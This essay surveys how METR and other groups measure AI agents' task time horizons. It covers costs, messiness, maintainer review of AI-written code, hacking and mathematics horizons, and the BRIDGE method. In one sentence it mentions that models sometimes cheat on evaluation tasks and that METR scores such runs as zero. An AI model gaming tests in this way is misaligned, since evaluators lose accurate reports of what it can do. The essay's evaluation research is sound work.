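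METR kept testing models for other purposes. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. An upper bound matters most for safety because it would show that a model can't yet do some dangerous kind of work. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, but it still sometimes misread subtle instructions.

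METR couldn't establish an upper bound from these results, and said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier AI research projects lasting several weeks.

By September, METR depended much more on the developer. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also drew on trends and results from its earlier risk report. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

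That may have been the best assessment available, since Anthropic knew things about the model that METR couldn't have found out in ten days. But the time horizon was useful partly because an outside group could measure it without relying on what a company chose to disclose, and much of that advantage was lost when the task suite saturated. METR published TH2 six and a half months after its 16-hour notice. At the 3.6-month doubling time in that update, the best horizon would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 over that period.

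### What it costs to time people on longer tasks

METR could write longer tasks and pay people to do them, as it had before, but each task would require more hours of work at a higher hourly rate.

Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts at the original suite combined. For the November update, METR paid $200 to $350 an hour for formal baselines, compared with $50 to $100 before bonuses for the original contractors. At the new rates, the 3,200 hours would cost between $640,000 and $1.1 million, not including the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

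Even that might not give two usable times per task, because METR uses only successful attempts. If contractors succeeded about half the time, as they did on the longer tasks in the original suite, METR would need roughly four attempts per task to get two successes. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total would be about 6,400 hours, at a cost of $1.3 million to $2.2 million.

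The time that human attempts take is also a problem. TH2 has tasks of up to 200 hours, which is five weeks of full-time work. Two attempts at one 200-hour task would cost $80,000 to $140,000. If both people started on the same day and worked 40 hours a week, the best AI time horizon would grow by about a quarter before they finished. METR would also have to find experts who could spend more than a month on a test.

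### TH2

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues extends the range of tasks from 30 hours to 200. They ran formal baselines on only three of the new tasks, so most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, as Faisal (2026) also notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR scored the difficulty of most tasks in the older suite by how long people took to complete them. Newsroom America describes METR's method this way, but the description doesn't fit most of TH2.

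On the new tasks with answers that can be checked, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. Faisal cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. The two statements are compatible. If the shared slope that METR's figures implied for TH1.1 also holds here, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should succeed at about 42% of 40-hour tasks, so it would sometimes finish a week's work but fail more often than not.

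With tasks this long, the choice of tasks can matter even more than it did on TH1.1. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave the example of agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, which translates code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Such projects have extremely precise specifications and would take people weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly but better than most people had expected. Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on such work in March 2026, when the best estimate on METR's suite was 12 hours. If so, a suite with many such projects would give a horizon around ten times as long as one made up of METR's usual tasks.

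Many long projects can be divided among several people, which also raises the question of whose time to count. A project that takes one person 200 hours might take a team of five little more than a week. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better measure of a task's difficulty than the time one person needs. The choice hardly mattered on the older suite, but the two measures could differ widely on a 200-hour task.

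METR also has to connect the new results to the old ones. Weak models fail nearly all the long tasks, so METR can't use TH2's additions to measure them, and it can't use TH1.1 to measure the strongest models. To fit a single trend, it needs results from mid-range models on both sets of tasks. Tasks with the same listed time must also be equally hard in both sets. Otherwise, models will seem to stall when they reach harder new tasks, or leap ahead when they reach easier ones. The January revision showed that this can happen even when the new and old tasks come from the same collection.

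### When most human times are estimates

Even if the listed task times are inaccurate, METR can still see which model solves more of the tasks, because a model's successes don't depend on how long anyone thinks a task takes. The broad rise since early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, is also too large to come from errors in the estimates alone. If every listed time on TH2 were four times too long, the best horizon now would still be nearly seven hours.

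The growth rate is more sensitive to errors in estimated task lengths. Suppose the best horizon really rises from 5 hours to 20 in eight months, doubling every four months. If METR has timed the five-hour tasks accurately but its estimates for longer tasks are double the true length, the measured horizon will rise from 5 hours to 40, doubling every 2.7 months. If those estimates are half the true length, it will rise from 5 hours to 10, doubling only once in the eight months. Over so short a period, an error shared by the long-task estimates can make steady growth look like an acceleration or a slowdown.

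ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that uncertainty in the human times hardly changed the doubling time, but this doesn't rule out an error of this kind. The people who estimate long tasks may all make the same mistake, such as forgetting how long debugging takes or picturing someone slower than a real expert. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error, which barely changed the doubling time because it applied equally to short and long tasks. A real error is less likely to affect both equally, because METR has timed most of the short tasks and estimated most of the long ones.

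Three formal baselines can reveal a gross mistake but not one of this size. About 80% of METR's earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the TH2 estimates are as rough, comparing three of them with perfectly accurate human times would still leave the estimates' average error uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, at the same 80% level. The human times would also be imprecise, since one skilled person can easily take twice as long as another.

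Longer tasks also make the chart harder for outsiders to check. Timing someone on a ten-minute task costs a few dollars, but doing so for the tasks that now determine the best models' horizons can cost tens of thousands. Readers who can't repeat the timings have to trust METR's judgment of how long the work would take.

Some checks need no new timings. Nguyen and Fithian advise reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. One such plot shows how difficult tasks of each length are for AI models. If estimated times on TH2 were badly inconsistent with those on the older tasks, the curve might have a step or a flat stretch where the new tasks begin. A flat stretch would be a reason to treat the hours in that range with caution, though it wouldn't show whether the estimates were wrong or the tasks were easier for AI than for people. Kinniment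 and colleagues devote an appendix to diagnostics for their time horizons.

They also calculate an index called MCI and describe how they model it in a separate appendix. An index such as Epoch AI's ECI doesn't depend on human times, but finding out how much human work a model can take on still requires someone to time or estimate that work.

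## Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Even with perfect human timings, we wouldn't know how well the hours on METR's chart describe ordinary work. Many jobs involve vague goals, other people and irreversible mistakes, and METR's task suite includes little of these. Kwa and colleagues called such properties "messiness", and in 2025 they tried to measure how much difference it makes.

### The messiness score

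Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they thought made real work harder than their tasks and expected to affect AI agents. Two of METR's contractors and a researcher marked whether each HCAST and RE-Bench task had each property. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has.

| Area | Properties worth one point each |
|---|---|
| Origin | The task comes from real life or represents a complete real job, and nobody has simplified it |
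| Scoring | A person does some of the scoring; the instructions leave the agent unsure how to weigh competing goals; an answer can meet the stated conditions and still be useless; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| Mistakes and resources | A resource can run out for good; the agent can't easily return to the starting point; a below-average professional might well make an irreversible mistake in the first half |
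| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell what caused an effect; an opponent exploits weaknesses; the agent has to coordinate with others or manage several processes at once |
| Demands on the agent | It has to seek out information it couldn't know in advance; deal with an unusual constraint; modify itself or its tools; make itself better at a wide range of tasks |

The tasks had an average score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

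To separate the effect of messiness from that of length, METR predicted the success rate on each task from how long it takes humans, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If agents succeed at half the tasks with a messiness score of 3, they should succeed at only about a third of equally long tasks with a score of 5.

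Very roughly, given the shared slope that METR's figures imply, lowering a 50% success rate by 8 points has the same effect as making the task one and a half times as long. At the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days, agents' time horizons grow by that factor in about two and a half months. If the pattern continued beyond the scores in the suite, which nobody has tested, writing a research paper would be as hard for an agent as a task of average messiness that takes a person 10 to 110 times as long.

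The rate of improvement matters more for forecasts. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was much slower or had levelled off. If that holds for real work, messiness delays when agents can do a job but doesn't change the doubling time.

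### How much the messiness result can show

The "messier" tasks were messy only compared with the rest of METR's suite. Comparing tasks that score perhaps 2 for messiness with tasks that score perhaps 5 can't show how fast agents are improving at jobs that score 12.

A program scores every task in the suite, so the data can't show how agents perform when a person has to judge the result. No task requires an agent to cooperate or compete with other autonomous agents. Very few tasks have severe consequences for a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive.

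Messier tasks tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores, so the finding about tasks under an hour depends on a small group of tasks. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain.

Kwa and colleagues also noted that they had chosen properties they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the score probably exaggerates how much messiness in general lowers success. They expected adjustments based on the score to work less well for much older or newer models.

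Outsiders have had trouble finding such properties. The forum post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested yes-or-no factors on METR's data and found little signal. Yes-or-no answers may be too crude. Another possible reason is that METR gives a run a score of zero if the model cheats, even on a task the model could have done honestly.

A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict the effect of making a task messier. In one HCAST task, the solver must find a fact in the "AR report", which is somewhere in a set of nested folders. METR made a messier version with meaningless file names, random numbers for folder names and no mention of the report in the question. People took 53 minutes on the messier version, up from 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original, o1 had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the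 file contained "ARA report" instead, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

On METR's scale, the change more than doubled the task's length while making it easier for o1. Messiness therefore isn't a single quantity that makes work harder for both people and AI. The similar rates of improvement are evidence against a sharp slowdown on slightly messier software tasks, but they provide little evidence about even messier work.

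### When working code isn't finished code

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgment. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. One issue called for a function that takes a piece out of a text without cutting an emoji in half. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

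METR scored the agent's work in two ways. It first ran the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions, which the agent couldn't see. This is algorithmic scoring, the kind METR uses for time horizons. METR staff then reviewed a sample of the solutions and judged whether each could go into the project without substantial further work. METR calls this holistic scoring. The staff left out runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

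The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 solutions, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to use.

| Fault | Share of the 11 solutions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function doesn't work correctly | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
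| Wrong formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these faults. In this small sample, all but the first fault were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed, so the test results were almost no help in judging whether the rest of the job was done.

The solutions that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, a third of the time the whole job had taken a maintainer. The average across all 15 solutions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. By these estimates, even the failed solutions left less work on average than starting from scratch, so a score of zero leaves out a lot of partial progress. But METR considers the estimates very rough, and the people who made them hadn't written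 the original solutions.

The 38% pass rate agrees well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour. METR's curve would predict about 44% success on tasks of 1.3 hours, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The horizon seems to have been a fair measure of how well the model could write the core working code for a real change.

It was a poor measure of finished work. None of the 15 attempts produced a usable solution, but the true rate could still have been as high as 18%. Even at that rate, a curve with the shared slope would give a horizon of only about 12 minutes for finished work on these projects.

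METR's baseliners, like the agents, only had to satisfy the scoring program, so lenient scoring doesn't give the agents an unfair advantage. If METR had required documentation and readable code, the agents would have succeeded less often, but the listed human times would also have been longer. It is therefore a mistake to read an hour on METR's scale as an hour of work that meets a large project's standards.

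Stdlib-js and hypothesis have hundreds of contributors and therefore strict rules on documentation, formatting and testing. Many software projects are less demanding. METR also used a basic scaffold and didn't write instructions tailored to each project. Such instructions might have prevented some of the faults. A commenter on the forum version, *METR Research Update*, thought the study could have big implications for time horizons and was surprised that few people had discussed it. They wouldn't take the exact numbers too seriously because the sample was so small, and they wanted someone to repeat the experiment.

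### Maintainers review AI code

Seven months later METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which used real maintainers and more AI models. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, and merging one "into main" means accepting it.) The study was based on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, which counts a software issue as solved if the new code passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

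The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. To adjust for this, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the reported problem. The types of fault varied by model. The maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's rejected changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5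 was much weaker than the Claude models.

The gap doesn't seem to come from maintainers being too strict. When METR counted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models still scored only about half as well as on the automatic tests. However, the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would make the human baseline slightly too high and exaggerate the gap.

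METR also estimated whether the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard:

| Comparison | Test score minus maintainer score (percentage points) | Difference in yearly improvement (percentage points, with standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
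| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap between the maintainers' scores and the test scores appears in every version, but the maintainers' scores don't always rise more slowly. In scikit-learn, they rose faster. METR considers the overall result only weak evidence of slower progress.

Even a clear difference in percentage-point gains wouldn't mean that time horizons grow more slowly under human review. Suppose maintainers always accept half the changes that pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the share of all changes that they accept rises from 20% to 40%. Both rates double, although the second rises by half as many percentage points.

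The same reasoning applies to METR's chart. If reviewers rejected half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests at every task length, agents would never reach a 50% success rate, so they would have no 50% horizon. But the task length at which 25% of their attempts were usable would be the same as the length at which 50% passed the tests, so it would double at the same pace. Human review would change the doubling time only if the share rejected changed as models improved or varied with task length.

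Larger code changes by agents may well fail more often. The human versions of the changes averaged about 17 lines in the 2026 study and more than 500 in the 2025 study, where METR found none of the agent's work usable. The two studies used different models and reviewers, so they don't prove that size made the difference. But a larger change gives an agent more chances to break a project's rules, and the horizons of the best models now depend on tasks that take people a day or more.

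METR itself gives the main replies to the 2026 study:

- Agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it.
- Better instructions could probably fix many of the faults in style and code quality.
- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better.

These are good reasons not to treat the rejections as a limit on what AI can do, and METR doesn't claim they are. But these reasons don't make the automatic scores more accurate, since the tests and the maintainers judged the same changes. Bad style also doesn't explain the changes that failed to fix the problem. And if an agent needs a reviewer's comments to finish a job, the job takes the reviewer's time too.

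The age of the models matters most for the current horizon. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of two to three hours, compared with up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. Maintainers may no longer reject half of what passes.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In both studies, a program could at least check whether the code worked. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks without such a check. METR chose these tasks because they resemble parts of AI research that depend on judgment.

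In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, though the best came close. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The result for evaluation design depends on how strict METR's standard was. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, and a design can be competent without being worth their time to build. Experts can reject good human work too, as maintainers did with about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. With a pass mark, a model whose designs improve from hopeless to nearly useful still scores zero. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

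Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks, and thought it would take much more work to understand their abilities fully.

Judgment also involves more than one skill. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models on political economy research against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study for a given question is closer to the well-defined problems that models are good at, while choosing a question requires judging what is worth knowing.

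### Why progress may depend on feedback

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score attempts quickly and correctly, as with code and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Human scoring is slow. In METR's 2025 test on its own code repository, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt. At that rate, one person would need about 29 years of full-time work to score a million attempts. It might take months to tell whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then a bad result could be due to poor execution or bad luck.

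Agents also need feedback while they work. Kwa and colleagues found that without tests or another easy way to check, all the models they examined often had trouble telling whether their solution was correct. The models were also slow to look for information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained how to use a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands first and read the file only after an error. If a wrong guess produces no error, the agent may never discover the mistake.

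Epoch AI cautioned that the speed-up it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's messiness result doesn't contradict this, because it covers automatically scored tasks and its data end in May 2025, before much of the growth in reinforcement learning.

Developers may get around the problem by using language models as judges. METR argued in 2025 that the gap between algorithmic and holistic scoring is less likely to be a lasting barrier if such judges can give useful scores on messier work. But METR's November results suggest that models still have trouble reliably recognising good arguments and useful evaluations, which would make them poor judges of either.

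Some evidence suggests that AI's judgment is also improving rapidly. Hall and Myers cite broader analyses of AI's "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. That would be slightly faster than METR's 3.6-month doubling time for horizons. Such rapid improvement is hard to reconcile with slow progress in judgment generally, but feedback may come much sooner on the choice of the next experiment than on the choice of a question for a whole research programme.

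METR can't easily settle the matter with a time horizon, because that requires a clear line between success and failure and a measure of how long each task takes a human. Realistic long tasks often have such complex criteria that a person has to grade them, and graders disagree. When METR tried different graders on its own repository, maintainers' scores correlated 88–91% with one another, but contractors' scores correlated only 50–60%. Expert graders are more consistent but scarce and expensive.

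Human time is also a worse measure of difficulty for this kind of work. A person who spends twice as long on a debugging task will usually get further. But someone choosing a research question might find a good one in ten minutes or not at all, so the time successful people take is a poor guide to how hard the task is. METR can still compare models with people on such tasks, as it did with the philosophical arguments, but the comparison doesn't produce a time horizon in hours.

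## Time horizons measured on other tasks and by other groups

To test whether its trend depends on the tasks it chose, METR has applied its method to existing benchmarks, and outside researchers have applied it to hacking and mathematics. Another group has used AI results to estimate how long tasks take people, without timing anyone.

### The check on SWE-bench Verified

As a check, Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons on SWE-bench Verified in the original paper, using its annotators' time estimates. These horizons grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

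The human times may explain much of the difference, because METR's contractors often took far longer on the easiest issues than the annotators had estimated. Suppose a weak model's horizon is 10 minutes by the annotators' estimates but 40 minutes by the contractors' times, while a strong model's is 80 minutes by either measure. The horizon then doubles three times between the two models by the annotators' estimates, but only once by the contractors' times. The check therefore supports exponential growth but is poor evidence of its speed.

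### Nine benchmarks from other fields

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks, mostly from scores that others had published. Some benchmarks give only an overall score for each model, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope on its own tasks, where each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then found the horizon that would produce the published score.

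On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months.

Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate but lagged by about two years. On the OSWorld benchmark, more than 75% of sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place, so part of the gap may come from poor mouse control. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the web page's underlying structure.

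The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so this trend may not hold for self-driving in general. It found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

All these results depend on human times that METR often had to estimate roughly:

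| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | An estimate of how test-takers should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | Kwa's approximate times on similar puzzles: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
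| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | The length of demonstrations, increased because people succeeded only 72% of the time |
| Tesla self-driving | Driving | Distance between driver interventions, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

METR found that the trends were fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths. The assumed slope also introduced error. On LiveCodeBench, where METR had enough data to measure the slope, it was much steeper than assumed. The assumed slope therefore overstated how much a model's horizon rose with each rise in its score, which made horizons appear to grow too fast.

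### Where length doesn't predict success

The method failed on questions about videos, where METR used the length of the video as the time a human would need. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, which would give it a time horizon of more than 16 hours even though it answered a third of the questions about 30- to 60-minute videos incorrectly.

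METR suspected that long videos contained a lot of irrelevant material, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, whose makers had marked the parts of each video needed for the answer. The length of those parts had little or no effect on the model's success. According to METR, this is because a question about a long video doesn't require more steps than a question about a short one.

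Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question about a video, because they can skip through it to find the answer. METR couldn't find timings of people answering the questions, and these might predict AI success better than video length does.

Because of cases like this, METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half the models. Payment for a task predicted failure no better than video length did. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1 didn't do significantly worse on the better-paid jobs.

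Even the benchmarks that passed METR's test are an unrepresentative sample. They are cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to train models on similar tasks. METR thought people might tend to create benchmarks for skills that AI was about to acquire. It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

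### Independent studies of hacking and mathematics

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, measured AI time horizons on hacking tasks as a self-funded hobby project. Later that year, in *extending cyber task horizons*, he announced plans to address the project's main weaknesses by paying a security expert to estimate task times, running each model several times and adding vulnerabilities from real software. Peters explains in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that his work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the results of Lyptus's larger study.

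The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured time horizons on hacking tasks, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* For mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical puzzles, usually by writing a program.

| Study | Tasks | Source of human times | Best horizon | Doubling time |
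|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 552 hacking tasks, from terminal commands to contest problems | Mostly estimates made with AI help; the first winning team's time for 40 contest problems | 6 minutes | 5 months |
| Lyptus, quoted by Clark, 2026 | Hacking tasks | A study with ten security professionals | 3.2 hours | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in isolated systems | Timings for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5; newer models near or beyond the suite's limit | 4.7 months at 80%, since late 2024 |
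| Holmes and Schmitt, 2026 | 50 Project Euler problems | The five fastest solvers of each problem | 4.3 hours | About 75 days |

Peters's six-minute horizon was about a tenth of METR's figure for software. He suggested that AI may be less suited to hacking because one wrong step can ruin an attack without any sign of what went wrong. But he based his time estimates on the winning times of elite teams, who are probably much faster than METR's baseliners. Each model had only one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 25 times.

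At his doubling time of five months, the horizon should have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus found a horizon of 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, which is more than ten times as long. Progress may have sped up, but Lyptus also had better data on how long the tasks take humans and gave models a larger token budget. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, models could use two million tokens per task. These differences in method make the gap between the two studies a poor measure of eight months' progress.

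### AISI's capped measurements

AISI reports the 80% horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, so its figures understate what the models can do. It couldn't calculate horizons without the cap because the models succeeded too often.

Even so, AISI's results are close to METR's software results. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 or 164 minutes, depending on the testing software. The 80% horizon is typically a fifth or a sixth as long, which would put it at 20 to 33 minutes, compared with AISI's 16. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over a similar period, close to the trend in its own results.

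AISI's own estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Leaving out any one model gave February estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted.

AISI couldn't tell how much better, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and none over 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the cap. AISI ran out of difficult tasks at about the same time as METR did.

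### Whose time counts on Project Euler

Project Euler records how long after a problem's publication each person solves it. Holmes and Schmitt used only the five fastest solvers, because slower ones may have started hours or days late. Their choice largely determines the horizon:

| Human time based on | GPT-5.4's 50% horizon | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest solver | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
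| Fastest five | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Fastest 20 | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 107 hours | 37.5 hours |

Every row uses the same model answers. Late starters probably inflate the longest horizons, while the shortest come from comparing AI with a few exceptional people. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI. The 75-day doubling time is based on only seven models, and at most four problems were longer than the best models' horizons.

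The underlying improvement was still large. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, succeeded in 15% of its attempts, while GPT-5.4, released a year later, succeeded in 89%, though the two models attempted somewhat different sets of problems.

Success also fell more sharply with length than on METR's tasks. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 2.7 times its 80% horizon, compared with about ten times on METR's suite. For GPT-5.4 the ratio was 3.2, almost exactly what Ord's half-life model predicts. Holmes and Schmitt also fitted a constant failure rate directly and got a half-life of 4.1 hours for GPT-5.4, close to its 4.3-hour horizon. The curves may be steeper because the problems are all of one kind, so those of the same length may differ less in difficulty than METR's tasks do.

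### BRIDGE: inferring human times from AI results

Timing people on every new benchmark is expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposed estimating human times from how well AI models do:

1. They collected the successes and failures of many AI models on METR's tasks and several other benchmarks.
2. They fitted an item-response model, in which a model's chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.
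3. For METR's 170 tasks, they fitted a straight line between b and the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26.
4. They used this line to predict human times for tasks on the other benchmarks from their difficulty alone.

For example, if people take an hour on METR tasks of a certain difficulty, they should take about five hours on a task two units harder. A model's 50% horizon is how long people should take, according to the line, on a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

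The line fitted METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the annotators' estimates. On Cybench, a set of hacking contest problems, 92% of predictions were between half and twice the first winning team's time. The estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions were much less accurate. But Liu and colleagues left out Cybench problems that no AI model had solved, so the test didn't cover the hardest ones.

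They found that horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's original seven, and called this independent validation of METR's result. It is only partly independent, for several reasons:

- The conversion from difficulty to hours comes from METR's human times. If METR overestimated its long tasks, BRIDGE will overestimate similarly difficult tasks elsewhere.
- METR's runs are also among the data that determine each model's ability.
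- The theoretical argument for a straight line assumes that time horizons grow exponentially, which is METR's own finding. The close fit to METR's tasks does support the line without this assumption.

BRIDGE also assumes that tasks equally difficult for AI take people equally long in every field. METR's results on computer use suggest otherwise. If a one-minute job on a computer screen is as hard for AI as an hour of programming, BRIDGE will predict that the job takes people an hour. Because BRIDGE gives each AI model one horizon for all fields, it can't reveal that a model's horizon is shorter in one of them. That requires real human times, as in the check on Cybench.

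BRIDGE can therefore help fill in missing times on benchmarks similar to METR's, but its estimates may differ from METR's. Liu and colleagues put the best model's horizon at about two hours and ranked Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. METR estimated nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

### Tasks from across the economy

The strongest evidence against applying time horizons to work in general comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, keeping only those where AI could plausibly save time on text-based work. They turned these into about 12,000 specific examples and collected answers from 41 AI models.

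People with experience of the work reported how long each example would take and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning that a manager could use it without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers succeeded.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from that average. Each doubling of length raised the odds of failure by about 8%. In 2025, METR had required an increase of at least 28% before it would calculate a horizon. When Mertens and colleagues fitted a similar curve to METR's data, each doubling raised the odds of failure by about 38%.

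They tested several explanations for the difference:

- METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost always complete. Leaving out the shortest ones made METR's curve only slightly flatter.
- Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve. To explain the whole difference, their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5.
- Combining models of different strength can also flatten a curve. But the curves for individual models were nearly all much flatter than METR's too.

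Mertens and colleagues thought the more likely cause of the difference from METR's results was that METR's tasks have more definite answers and cover a narrower range of skills. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference, because their curve for computing and mathematical occupations was almost as flat as their overall curve.

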